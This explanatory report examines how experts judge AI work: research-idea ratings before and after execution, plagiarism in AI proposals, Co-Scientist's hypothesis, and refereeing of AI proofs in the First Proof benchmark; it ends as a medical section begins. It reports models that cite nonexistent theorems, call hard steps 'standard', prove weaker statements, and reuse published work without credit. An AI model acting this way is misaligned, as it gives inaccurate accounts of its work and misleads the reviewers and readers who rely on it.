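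The exam is written, but like an oral exam it asks people to defend their choices, and seven participants wanted to be able to reply to the examiner. Because Payan and colleagues tested only people, the link between score and understanding has been established only for people, as with the haiku. The exam works on people because few can master a stranger's paper in a day. One participant had an AI system explain the unfamiliar paper beforehand and still scored 1.3. A language model can take in the whole paper in seconds, so a score of 50 would not mean it understood the paper as well as the author.

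Two of the question types should carry over well. Asking for an unstated reason, or for conditions under which a finding would fail, requires an answer that is not in the paper and that a textbook definition cannot supply. The marking would have to change, though, because if GPT-5.6 Sol writes the criteria, a similar model may meet them just by sharing its assumptions, including the wrong ones. The person who wrote the paper would be a safer examiner and could ask follow-up questions, as the Langley scientists might have done.

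In one study, learners preferred hints from a computer to help from a teacher, and one of the sample questions is when that preference might weaken or reverse. Even the researcher who ran the study can say only whether a model's answer is plausible, because finding out whether it is true would take another experiment.

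## Researchers rate AI research ideas before and after carrying them out

Supervisors, grant panels and conference reviewers usually have to judge a research idea before anyone has tested it. Two linked studies at Stanford University measured how well such judgements hold up. Researchers rated ideas from people and from a language model, and other researchers then spent months carrying some of them out.

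### Rating the plan

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers in natural language processing, the study of human language in computer science, for one idea each. The ideas had to be about prompting, or improving a language model's results by changing its instructions, because such projects take few resources to test. A program built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, generated competing ideas. Then 79 researchers, including 24 who had written an idea, wrote 298 reviews without knowing whether a person or the program had produced each idea.

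The program's ideas could have been rated higher just for having more fashionable topics or smoother writing. To keep the topics comparable, each researcher picked one of seven, such as bias or mathematics, and the program wrote an idea on the same one. Everyone also filled in the same template, and a language model rewrote all the proposals in one style. Si checked by hand that the rewriting had preserved the content of the researchers' ideas. In a small test, experts who tried to tell which rewritten proposals came from the program were right half the time, no better than guessing. The program's proposals were still longer, averaging 1,186 words compared with 902 for the researchers', and a longer plan may look better thought out.

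Reviewers gave the AI ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, against 4.84 for the researchers' ideas. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, 6.34 against 6.61, but that gap could easily be due to chance. The novelty gap was unlikely to be due to chance, whether Si and colleagues treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point.

However, individual reviewers often disagreed. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers in half, used one half's scores to pick out the best and worst quarters of the ideas, and checked whether the other half sorted them the same way. The two halves matched 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the same measure, reviewers of language-model papers submitted to ICLR, a large AI conference, reached 71.9%, probably because they could see results. Averaging over a hundred reviews removes much of the noise, so reviewers as a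 group did find the AI ideas more novel, but one reviewer's score for one idea is very unreliable.

The researchers did not submit their best ideas either. Of the 49, 37 came up with their idea for the study, within ten days, and on average they ranked it at about the top 43% of their own past ideas. The program, by contrast, generated 4,000 candidates on each topic, only about 200 of them distinct, and entered the ones it ranked highest.

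The researchers' overall scores correlated strongly with how exciting (0.85) and how novel (0.73) they found an idea, but hardly at all with how feasible they found it (0.10).

### Carrying out the plan

In the follow-up study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out one idea each, 19 written by people and 24 by the model. The researchers named their preferred topics and each received a random idea on one of them, without being told whether a person or the model had written it. They had three months and spent 103 hours on average. They could adjust the experiments but not the method, and they handed in their code and a short paper. Then 58 reviewers wrote 181 blind reviews. The table shows the average scores of the 43 ideas before and after they were carried out.

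| Score out of 10 | Researchers' ideas, before | Researchers' ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Once carried out, the researchers' ideas kept the same scores, except for a 0.6-point drop in the overall score. The model's ideas lost about one point for novelty and nearly two on every other measure.

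Reviewers of the proposals had to assume how the experiments would turn out. One wrote of an AI idea, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". A reviewer of a finished project, who could see the results, noted that an elaborate AI-designed method for making a model empathetic barely improved on a basic prompt asking for empathy. Reviewers of the finished projects also objected to missing comparisons, unusual measures of success and high computing costs. They clearly gave missing comparisons and high costs more weight than reviewers of the proposals had. The 2025 study says that reviewers almost entirely overlooked such weaknesses at the proposal stage, which is too strong, since the 2024 study lists both among the common complaints about AI ideas.

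Reviewers initially gave the model's ideas some credit for studies that were never carried out. One AI proposal, on having a model play roles from different cultures, included a study in which native speakers would rate the results, which a reviewer singled out as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried out the project replaced the native speakers with a language model to save time and money, and a later reviewer complained that there was no human evaluation. Six of the 24 AI ideas had a human study replaced in this way, and none of the researchers' ideas did. Excluding those six did not change the main result. Still, researchers who have paid for such a study know to leave it out of a three-month plan, whereas a model can propose recruiting experts without bearing the expense.

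Scores for the model's ideas fell more than scores for the researchers' ideas on all four measures, and differences that large would seldom arise by chance (p-values from 0.001 to 0.025). The evidence that the researchers' ideas ended up better is much weaker. They finished ahead on every measure, but none of those leads is statistically significant when each idea counts as one data point. Several become significant when all 181 reviews are counted separately, but four or five reviews of the same project are not independent evidence. The study supports the conclusion that the model's lead disappeared, but it leaves open whether the researchers' ideas were better.

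Luck may also have exaggerated the fall. The 24 AI ideas in the follow-up started with an average of 6.0 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for AI ideas in the original study. The 19 human ideas started at 4.8, compared with 5.1 for all 49. When scores are this noisy, unusually high or low ones tend to move closer to the average on a second rating. This could account for up to 0.8 points of the 1.8-point difference between the two groups' changes in effectiveness, which would leave at least 1 point that luck doesn't explain.

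Scores given before the work were only weakly related to scores given after it, and the AI ideas that had most excited reviewers as plans tended to excite them less than the others once finished. A rating of a plan therefore mostly measures how plausible it is, or how good the project would be if it worked. The expert reviewers in this study were not very good at predicting whether a project would work.

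### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the 43 projects with the models of 2026. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with a blind comparison of 96 proposals from six models released in 2025 and 2026 and 96 research papers from 2026. Eleven reviewers scored the documents from 0 to 100, with two reviews per document. The proposals scored slightly lower than the papers for presentation (58 against 63) and much lower for expected success (50 against 71). Proposals from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest of the six models, scored higher than the papers for soundness, presentation and contribution, but lower for feasibility and expected success.

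The 2026 reviewers expected the AI ideas to fail more often than people's, whereas the 2024 reviewers had expected them to do slightly better. The 2026 reviewers may have been better judges, but they may also have marked down ideas they thought came from AI, since they labelled 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39% of the papers. The comparison was also harder on the models, because a published paper has been through more selection than a new idea. Nobody carried out the proposals, so there is no way to tell whether the 2026 reviewers' expectations were more accurate than those of 2024. The six models included small, cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 but none of the leading laboratories' best.

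*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) describes a small test in which AI ideas also did poorly on novelty. An expert compared 30 pairs of ideas, each with one generated by AI and one already known to be novel, without knowing which was which, and judged none of the AI ideas novel. However, the test used only one expert, and 25 of the pairs were chosen because an AI judge had got them wrong.

Experts still disagree about ideas from current models. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 ideas generated with GPT-6 Astra, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.57. They agreed least on soundness, which is close to what an experiment would test.

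Scientists also seem to value different qualities in an idea when they might work on it themselves. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, had 26 models propose hypotheses for problems from recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and asked the scientists who wrote those papers to rate them. In 25,139 sets of ratings, the scientists' willingness to pursue a hypothesis depended more than twice as much on how likely they thought it was to be true as on its novelty. By contrast, the Stanford reviewers, who were rating other people's plans, had rewarded novelty and excitement.

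Authors in the survey preferred hypotheses that resembled their own, and rated those hypotheses as more probable but less novel. Frequently cited scientists were less willing than others to pursue the AI hypotheses, although they rated them no less novel, feasible or probable. Bao and colleagues interpret this as reluctance rather than a judgement of quality. If so, a developer who asked only "Would you work on this?" would underestimate the models when the raters were frequently cited scientists.

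In some areas of AI research, people can test ideas instead of guessing which will work. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), three models (Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) each proposed 50 ideas for improving a piece of machine learning, then wrote and ran the code to test them. Each model's best idea beat the original solution. This result reveals little about the typical idea, but when tests take so few resources, a developer can tolerate 49 failures to find one idea that works. The method works only where a program can score the result.

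### Looking for the source

An idea can work in practice even if someone else had it first. In the 2024 study, 80 of the 298 reviews linked to earlier papers to show that a proposal was not new. But reviewers normally assume that authors have credited their sources, and they spend perhaps half an hour on each proposal. They treat an idea as novel if they can't think of anything similar.

For *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Gupta and Pruthi told 13 experts to presume that each proposal was plagiarised and to look for the original. The experts examined 50 AI-written documents: 36 new proposals that the pair generated with the Stanford group's program, and 14 examples that earlier researchers had published to show what their systems could do. They scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a method that matched one or two earlier papers step by step). A score of 4 meant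 that much of the method was a mixture of two or three earlier papers. Gupta and Pruthi counted both 4 and 5 as plagiarism, and asked the researchers who wrote the earlier papers to check.

Those authors confirmed 12 cases, or 24% of the documents. Including cases where the authors could not be reached raises the share to 36%. The higher figure is probably too high, because experts who are told to look for copying will sometimes allege it wrongly. The published counts imply that authors responded to 18 accusations and lowered the scores for six of them to a 3 or a 2. The authors are not neutral either, since people can be quick to see their own work in somebody else's.

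One of the confirmed copies was a proposal called "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", which the Stanford group had printed as a randomly chosen example. It described a way to estimate how uncertain a language model is about an answer. The original reviewers had given it an average overall score of 6, more than a point above the typical AI idea. Gupta and Pruthi's experts matched its method, part by part, to a 2023 paper, and that paper's authors agreed. New vocabulary can make an old method look original to anyone who isn't searching for the earlier work. The proposal used "resonance graph" for what the paper called a "weighted adjacency matrix", a standard term for a grid of numbers recording how strongly items are connected.

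Software did no better at finding sources. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise published papers as new proposals. Models given a proposal together with its source recognised about 89% of the copies, but Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, found none of the 36 it was tried on. The hard part is finding the original, as it is for mathematicians when an AI-written proof reuses a published argument without credit.

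The study had no human-written proposals for comparison, so the 24% figure does not show that models copy more than people do. Researchers also reinvent old methods, and experts told to presume plagiarism might have found sources for many of the Stanford researchers' ideas too. Still, the study shows that qualified experts can give a copied method a good score in blind review.

### A hypothesis nobody had published

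The best-known case of a scientist being astonished by an AI system's idea comes from microbiology. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London study cf-PICIs, stretches of DNA that spread between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. A cf-PICI builds its own protein shell but needs a tail to get into a new cell, and it takes one from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. The group wanted to know how cf-PICIs had reached so many species when a phage's tail fits only certain hosts. They concluded that cf-PICIs take tails from the phages of unrelated species, a result later published in *Cell* (He, Patkowski and colleagues, 2025).

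Before his laboratory published its answer, Penadés put the question to Co-Scientist, a Google system in which several language-model agents propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), it returned five hypotheses within two days and ranked the laboratory's answer first. Penadés was so surprised that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, which it did not.

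*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Google's paper on the system, presents the result as an independent rediscovery of a finding that had taken a laboratory about ten years, and says the system had "only minimal background information". Penadés tried several other AI systems and none found the answer, which supports this interpretation.

New Scientist's report on the case, included in Fanatical Futurist's *Biotech and enhanced humans* (2025), supports another reading. The system had received a 2023 paper by Penadés's team on how these elements steal phage tails to spread. At the time, the team believed that a cf-PICI could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later discovered that it could also pick up tails floating outside. The system may simply have missed the supposed restriction. "Everything was already published, but in different bits", Penadés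 said, and the system put the bits together.

Horizons' *Large language models* reports that the system received the research question, the team's introduction and its list of references. This may count as minimal background, but people who already knew the answer wrote it, and an introduction tends to lead towards the result. The cuprate specialists gave their systems similar help by choosing the library.

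Both readings can be largely true. Much good research consists of combining published findings, and this combination can't have been obvious, because some of the other systems failed even when given the paper containing the answer. Somebody could have tested which reading was right by asking Co-Scientist why a cf-PICI should not be limited to tails from its own cell, and what experiment would show it. If the system had overlooked that restriction, it would have had no reason to give for lifting it.

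Comparing the system's two days with the laboratory's ten years is misleading, because the system only proposed an explanation, while the laboratory also proved one. Without the laboratory's experiments, the system's top hypothesis would have been one of five plausible suggestions.

Penadés's surprise is weak evidence that the idea was original. Surprise depends on what an expert expects an AI system to produce, and he didn't expect it to produce an idea he had shared with nobody outside his laboratory. He was also the person best placed to see how close his 2023 paper had come to the answer. If a short step from his own published work could surprise him, a reviewer who has never read a proposal's source will be surprised much more easily.

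He also co-wrote *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the system, though he told New Scientist that he had received no funding from Google. His laboratory has since followed up some of the other four hypotheses, which may be a better test because nobody knew the answers beforehand.

Another of those co-authors, Gary Peltz of Stanford, tested his judgement against Co-Scientist's. He was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a dangerous scarring of the liver. He chose two based on the literature and his decades of experience, and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs showed any benefit, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring and helped the cells regenerate. An expert comparing the two lists beforehand would have had good reason to prefer Peltz's. However,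 five drugs are too few to rank a scientist against a machine, and many drugs that work on cells fail in patients.

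## Mathematicians referee AI proofs

Mathematicians have found AI proofs hard to check, partly because models make mistakes that mathematicians don't expect from anyone able to write a proof. They should still find it easier than most experts to decide whether a model's work is correct, because all the evidence is on the page, whereas a reviewer of a research plan has to guess how the experiment will turn out. A mathematician can check whether each step follows from the earlier ones, and a single false step that nobody can repair makes the whole proof invalid.

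In 2025 the research group Epoch AI asked mathematicians to read the reasoning of o3-mini-high, an OpenAI model since replaced, on difficult problems with short final answers. The mathematicians said the model knew a great deal of mathematics but relied on informal hunches, which are enough when a program checks only the final answer, and seldom tried to prove them.

First Proof, a project that eleven mathematicians began in February 2026, requires models to write a whole proof. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues explain in *First Proof* (2026) that each of the ten problems in the first batch came up in a contributor's own research. The contributor had solved it, usually in five pages or fewer, but had not published the solution, so models had no finished answer to copy. A judge who has already solved the problem also knows which step is hard and can check it first.

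### Confident proofs of ten problems

Just before releasing the problems, the organisers tried them on ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, reports that the models produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but only the proofs for problems 9 and 10 were correct. Both problems were close to published work. Problem 9 was a variant of a theorem that its contributor had published in 2024. Tammy Kolda, who wrote the official solution to problem 10, thought the model's solution was better, then found its main idea in an earlier paper.

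The contributors' comments on the other eight describe how they recognised a bad proof, often before finding the faulty line. Problem 8 was about whether a certain kind of surface made of flat faces can always be smoothed. The models smoothed it near each corner and then along each edge. Mohammed Abouzaid, who set the problem, knew there had to be a gap because the proofs contained no discussion of whether the adjustments at the corners were compatible with those along the edges. Reading carefully, he found that one model had claimed to choose regions around the edges that did not overlap those around the corners, which is impossible because every edge ends at a corner.

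Shmuel Weinberger could reject a family of proofs of problem 7 at once because they all relied on the same two properties of the object in question, and a published example has both properties but contradicts the conclusion. No proof that uses only those properties can succeed, however convincing its individual steps. He also used an example a student could follow, sliding an infinite line along itself, to refute one of the theorems in the proofs.

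In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Abouzaid describes the reaction an AI proof can provoke: "No human who would know what all these words mean would make this mistake". A referee who assumes a model has basic competence because it uses advanced terms correctly will overestimate its understanding.

### OpenAI withdraws a proof

OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the ten problems, with some human guidance, and posted its attempts a minute after the organisers released the official solutions. Its chief scientist said he and his colleagues thought six had a high chance of being correct. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) withdrew the proof of problem 2, reducing the count to five. OpenAI attributed the change to the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians, but did not say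 which step was wrong.

The commentary could not have been about OpenAI's proof, which nobody outside the company had seen when the organisers wrote it. It explains where ChatGPT 5.2 Pro went wrong on the same problem. Paul Nelson, who set it, had asked for a single function *W* that works for every member *π* of a large family. Some attempts chose a different *W* for each *π*, which is much easier and already well known. The two statements differ only in the order of their first two parts:

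- **What Nelson asked for:** ∃*W* ∀*π*, *W* works for *π* (there is a *W* that works for every *π*).
- **What some attempts proved:** ∀*π* ∃*W*, *W* works for *π* (for every *π* there is some *W* that works).

It is the difference between one key that opens every door in a building and a building where every door has a key.

ChatGPT's best attempt avoided this mistake. It chose a suitable *W* and correctly reduced the problem to showing that a certain integral is not zero. An integral can be zero when positive and negative contributions cancel. To prevent this, ChatGPT looked for a second function, *V*, that would make the quantity under the integral constant wherever it was not zero. Nelson tried the smallest case and showed that the quantity usually varies, so this plan cannot work. He then looked for the first place where the proof attributed a property to *V* that such functions do not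 generally have, and found it in what ChatGPT called a "standard Howe-vector existence result", whose condition on *V* never holds.

OpenAI's proof may have failed at the same step or at a different one. Either way, the experts who advised the company had judged an incorrect proof likely to be correct, and an explanation of where the problem is difficult helped change the verdict.

### Seven experts on one Google proof

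Google DeepMind's system, Aletheia, offered proofs of six problems and left the other four unanswered. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) report in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* that the experts they consulted unanimously accepted a proof for five of the six. The experts disagreed only on problem 8. Three specialists had accepted its proof when a mathematician at Google raised doubts, so the team asked more people. In the end, five of the seven experts accepted it, while one specialist and one mathematician from a neighbouring field considered it incomplete.

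According to Feng and colleagues, the seven referees agreed about the mathematics and disagreed only about whether the proof was publishable after minor revisions. None had found an error, and most thought parts of the proof were vague. But missing detail matters more in the step from the corners to the edges, which the doubters called the shakiest, because the organisers' trial proofs had failed there.

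A small panel could easily have missed this disagreement. If Google had picked two of the seven experts at random, there was a 48% chance that both would have accepted the proof (5/7 × 4/6). With three experts, the chance that all would have accepted it was 29%. Google relied on two experts for its verdict on problem 10 and three for problem 7.

*RMA* (2026), a later study that used the same ten problems, had at least three experts judge each proof. It counted a proof as correct if they all accepted it, incorrect if they all rejected it, and inconclusive otherwise. Under that rule, Google's proof of problem 8 would be inconclusive. This is more informative than a majority vote, but adding experts can only make a clear verdict less likely.

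### Thirty referees and 39 proofs

For the second batch, in June 2026, the organisers ran the systems themselves to make sure nobody was helping. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, with one prompt per problem, and three harnesses. A harness is software that calls a model many times to break up a problem and check the work. A technical failure left one harness, ProofCouncil, without an answer to problem 6, so the referees had 39 proofs to grade instead of 40.

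The organisers replaced the systems' names with animal names and gave each proof to two or three specialists from a pool of 30. Referees could call a proof essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. When they were unsure whether a gap was minor, they had to decide whether they would trust a competent mathematician's fix without seeing it. A correct, comprehensible proof could not be graded below "minor revisions", however poor its writing or citations. The editors combined the recommendations into one verdict for each proof and counted the top two grades as passes.

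| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| All | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 |

Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing proof, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that no single system scored seven. ProofCouncil came closest with six. Momus's developers say timeouts corrupted its run.

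The referees rarely disagreed. The editors' written summaries give the individual referees' recommendations for 24 of the 39 proofs, and the referees were unanimous on 22 of those. They differed over ProofCouncil's proof for problem 1, which one called essentially flawless and another returned for minor revisions, mainly for unclear wording. They also debated whether ProofCouncil's proof for problem 8 needed major revisions or rejection. Neither difference affected whether the proof passed, so the referees agreed on whether each of the 24 should pass. The summaries do not give each referee's grade for the other 15, where there may have been more disagreement.

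The referees agreed with one another far more than the Stanford reviewers did about research ideas. One reason is that a referee who finds a false step in a proof can show it to a colleague, whereas a reviewer who expects an experiment to fail can only argue that it will. But the referees also met for two days at Harvard and could ask one another to clarify the mathematics, so they were not working in complete isolation. Many of the rejected proofs were also easy to reject. For example, Momus tried to prove the opposite of the correct answers to problems 1 and 8.

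The referees could check answers against the official solutions, but these only partly helped them judge whether a new proof was correct. ProofCouncil's proof for problem 5, on equations with random noise, took a different route from the contributors' proof and established a stronger intermediate result. All three referees called it essentially flawless. There was no independent check on their verdict, so the study cannot show how often referees accept incorrect proofs.

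### Routine steps in full, hard steps asserted

Referees of different problems reported that the systems wrote out the routine parts of an argument in meticulous detail, then passed quickly over the most difficult step. The systems often wrote that this step followed from "standard arguments" or cited a paper that did not contain the claim. The UCLA harness, for example, explained that (*d* − 1) − *b* = *d* − *b* − 1. ChatGPT's proof for problem 8 covered the easy material at length but the crucial step in one vague paragraph, citing important works unrelated to that step.

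ChatGPT answered problem 4 by quoting a theorem almost identical to the one it had to prove. It attributed the theorem to a paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem, but the paper contains no such theorem. For problem 3, it cited a lemma (a minor theorem that helps to prove a larger one) as an established result. The referees pointed out that even a slightly weaker version of the lemma would settle a form of a conjecture that is still open.

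These inventions would not fool many specialists, but ChatGPT's mistake in problem 5 was subtler. It cited a theorem as holding everywhere when the theorem holds only almost everywhere, which allows exceptions with zero probability. The whole difficulty of the problem was ruling out those exceptions, and ChatGPT had identified this as the key point. The editors thought a non-expert would struggle to find the error.

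Mathematicians writing for colleagues usually give an easy step a line and a hard step a page, so readers learn to take a short justification as a sign that the step is easy. The models' proofs instead give easy steps pages and hard steps a line. After several pages of correct calculation, a reader may also trust the next paragraph more than they should. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Scientific American that models also bury crucial mistakes inside tedious calculations, which readers are tempted to skim.

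Referees can protect themselves by deciding which step is hardest before they read the proof. The contributors to the second batch did something similar when they wrote down in advance what they thought each problem required. Sam Payne and Jidong Wang, who set problem 8, predicted that a strong AI system would probably find the right construction but might well fail to verify that it worked. None of the four systems passed. The central gap in ProofCouncil's proof was a fact needed to verify its construction. The proof attributed this fact to the literature. The referees thought it was probably true, but after a long time they had found only ideas for how to prove it.

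Some systems avoided the hard step by proving something else. The UCLA harness proved a weaker theorem than the one in problem 4, and its answer to problem 10 did not address the problem. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned the 39 proofs and the referees' objections into a test for AI proof checkers. Because of answers like these, it added a preliminary step in which the checker determines whether the proof is about the assigned problem.

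The clarity of a proof was a poor guide to its correctness. The referees found ChatGPT's failed proof for problem 8 mostly clear. They judged its proof for problem 6 essentially flawless, though one said it was "not well written" and another said it followed the human strategy "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out".

### A familiar proof without its author's name

Problem 2 came from Richard Schwartz, who had recently settled an old question about Möbius bands, the loops made by giving a strip of paper a half twist and joining its ends. He proved that the strip must be more than √3 (about 1.73) times as long as it is wide. For First Proof, he replaced the paper with a strip of triangles that can stretch and shrink in certain ways. The limit is still √3, but his published theorem doesn't apply because it is about paper that bends without stretching.

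Before the test, Schwartz wrote that a system would have to either find its own proof or recognise that his paper was relevant, "understand its proofs, and translate everything into a different category of maps". He expected a good graduate student who knew his paper to be able to do this fairly quickly, but thought someone who didn't might need years.

ProofCouncil, the UCLA harness and ChatGPT all translated Schwartz's proof. ProofCouncil followed his paper line by line in places, including its terms and the labels B, T, D and H, without citing it. The UCLA harness used the same labels and cited two older papers on the subject but not Schwartz's. One referee, evidently Schwartz, wrote that "it is pretty shocking that mine is not [cited]." ChatGPT cited the paper, but only as background for the second half of its proof, even though it was the first half that followed the paper closely.

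The editors thought a journal would probably have immediately rejected a human author who borrowed as ProofCouncil did. All three proofs nevertheless received "minor revisions", because the mathematics was correct and the rules did not allow a lower grade. Like the researchers who traced AI research ideas to earlier papers, the referees could identify the copying only because they knew the source. The scientists at NASA had mostly overlooked faulty citations, but it is hard for referees to overlook a missing citation to their own paper.

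By Schwartz's standard, translating his proof correctly requires some understanding of it. Momus's failure supports this view. It applied his theorem directly to the new problem, even though the theorem assumes that nothing stretches and the triangles do. The other three systems wrote as if they knew that they could reuse the argument but not the theorem itself. Asking a system why the theorem doesn't apply, and which steps of the old proof have to change, would test this understanding more directly. ProofCouncil also went beyond translation in the second half of its proof, with a construction from six triangles that surprised the referees.

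A referee who did not know Schwartz's paper might have credited the systems with an original proof of a result that had taken its discoverer about four years. But treating the copying as evidence of mere imitation might have given the systems too little credit.

### Marks below zero

First Proof changed its grading for the third batch, in October 2026, to deal with confident wrong proofs and missing citations. According to its *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), about 30 referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the correctness scale as −1 to 1. A proof counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5, and a system that declined to answer scored 0.

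The second batch had no penalty for a wrong proof, so a system might as well always submit one. Suppose instead that a right proof scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, and the system estimates that its proof has probability *p* of being right. Its expected score is *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, so the best policy is to submit a proof only if *p* is more than one half. This scoring saves referees' time and rewards a system for recognising what it cannot do.

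| System | Main model | Problems solved out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one query per problem | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Siege declined five of the ten problems and solved three of the others, so 60% of the proofs it submitted were correct. GPT-6 Astra submitted proofs for all ten and got 70% right. With so few problems, the difference could easily be chance, but declining half of them did not make Siege noticeably more reliable than GPT-6 Astra.

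Each of the ten problems was solved correctly by at least one system. First Proof (2026) reports in its press release that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June. ProofCouncil had passed only six then, so the organisers seem to have credited it with the problem it lost to a technical failure. The comparison is also loose because the batches contained different problems, and the page limit for contributors' proofs rose from eight in June to 12 in October.

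Separate scores revealed weaknesses that a single grade would have hidden. Referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten proofs, so at least three of its seven correct proofs had inadequate citations. Seven of ProofCouncil's proofs had adequate citations, but a third of its answers averaged below zero for exposition. A developer trying to teach a model mathematics needs to know which kind of problem a proof has, but in June "minor revisions" could mean a mathematical slip, a missing citation or an unreadable page.

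### What a computer can check

A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks each step of a proof, written in a formal language, against fixed logical rules. It doesn't accept a step because an author calls it standard, and a proof can use a theorem from another paper only once somebody has put that theorem's proof into Lean too. This prevents a model from getting past a hard step in its usual way. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) uses Lean to test models on 68 problems that nobody had solved by August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, so the test needs neither a known answer nor a referee to check the proof.

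Human referees could not keep up with the new proofs. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. First Proof had needed 30 referees for 39 proofs. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counts 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. About 156 of the results (42%) came with complete Lean proofs. The correctness of the rest still depends at least partly on readers. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, though repairs are normal in research mathematics.

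One of the results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose nontrivial zeros determine how the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all these zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. The proof takes 199 pages, but a reader can judge whether it is correct by studying only the nine-line formal statement, which uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's shared library. In November, an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis itself. Replacing 7/8 with 1/2 in the October statement gives the full hypothesis, so a mathematician can check that the hypothesis has been formalized correctly without following the proof.

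Most problems are less familiar, and Lean does not check whether a formal statement is the one somebody meant to prove. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements as a whole matched the original problems. The two versions of Nelson's problem show how small a mismatch can be. If someone had written "for every *π* there is a *W*" instead of "there is a single *W* that works for every *π*", Lean would have accepted a correct proof of the easy version.

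Sometimes even the original problem is unclear. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how an AI proof settled one reading of a vaguely worded problem by Paul Erdős. Participants in an online forum then agreed that another reading was intended and that the result was only partial. GPT-5.2 Pro later extended the argument to the intended reading. Lean could have certified a proof of either reading, but only people who knew the subject could decide which one mattered.

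Other questions are difficult to express as a single formal statement. In the first batch, Lauren Williams asked for a nontrivial random process that settles into a given pattern of probabilities. By "nontrivial", she meant that the rules of the process should not be written in terms of the formulas for that pattern. Models responded with a well-known method that uses those formulas to build such a process for any pattern. This answer would satisfy a formal statement that required only that the process exist. Problem 3 in the second batch asked for which probabilities an inequality holds. Nobody could have formalised the complete answer, because even the contributors had proved the inequality only for extremely small probabilities. The referees still gave ProofCouncil a pass for a correct and partly new contribution.

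Computer checking could provide the reference standard that First Proof lacked. Researchers could give referees a mix of ordinary written versions of Lean-verified proofs and copies with planted errors, then count how many of the faulty copies the referees pass. The planted errors would have to resemble those that models make, such as falsely claiming that a hard step is standard. A proof that nobody has managed to put into Lean would be a poor substitute for a faulty one, since it may be correct but hard to formalise.

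A proof can also pass Lean without explaining why the theorem is true. Abouzaid told Howlett that the correct AI proofs he had seen had "the flavor of 19th-century mathematics". In his comments on problem 8 of the first batch, he wrote that the models' proofs could be repaired with long calculations, but that these would become extremely burdensome in more general cases. His own proof avoids most of that work, and other experts can easily extend it to new settings and higher dimensions. A referee could similarly test whether a model understands its own proof by asking it to extend the argument to a setting the problem did not mention.

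## Doctors judge medical advice and disagree with one another

A doctor who rejects a colleague's advice often can't point to an error as definite as a false step in a proof. The patient's outcome may not settle the disagreement either, because some patients recover despite the wrong treatment and others die despite the right one. The developers of MYCIN, a program for choosing antibiotics, faced this problem at Stanford University in the 1970s. MYCIN asked questions about a patient and applied rules based on the experience of infectious disease specialists. Its developers decided to call its advice correct if experts agreed with it, even if the program and the experts both turned out to be wrong.

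### Judges who knew they were rating a computer

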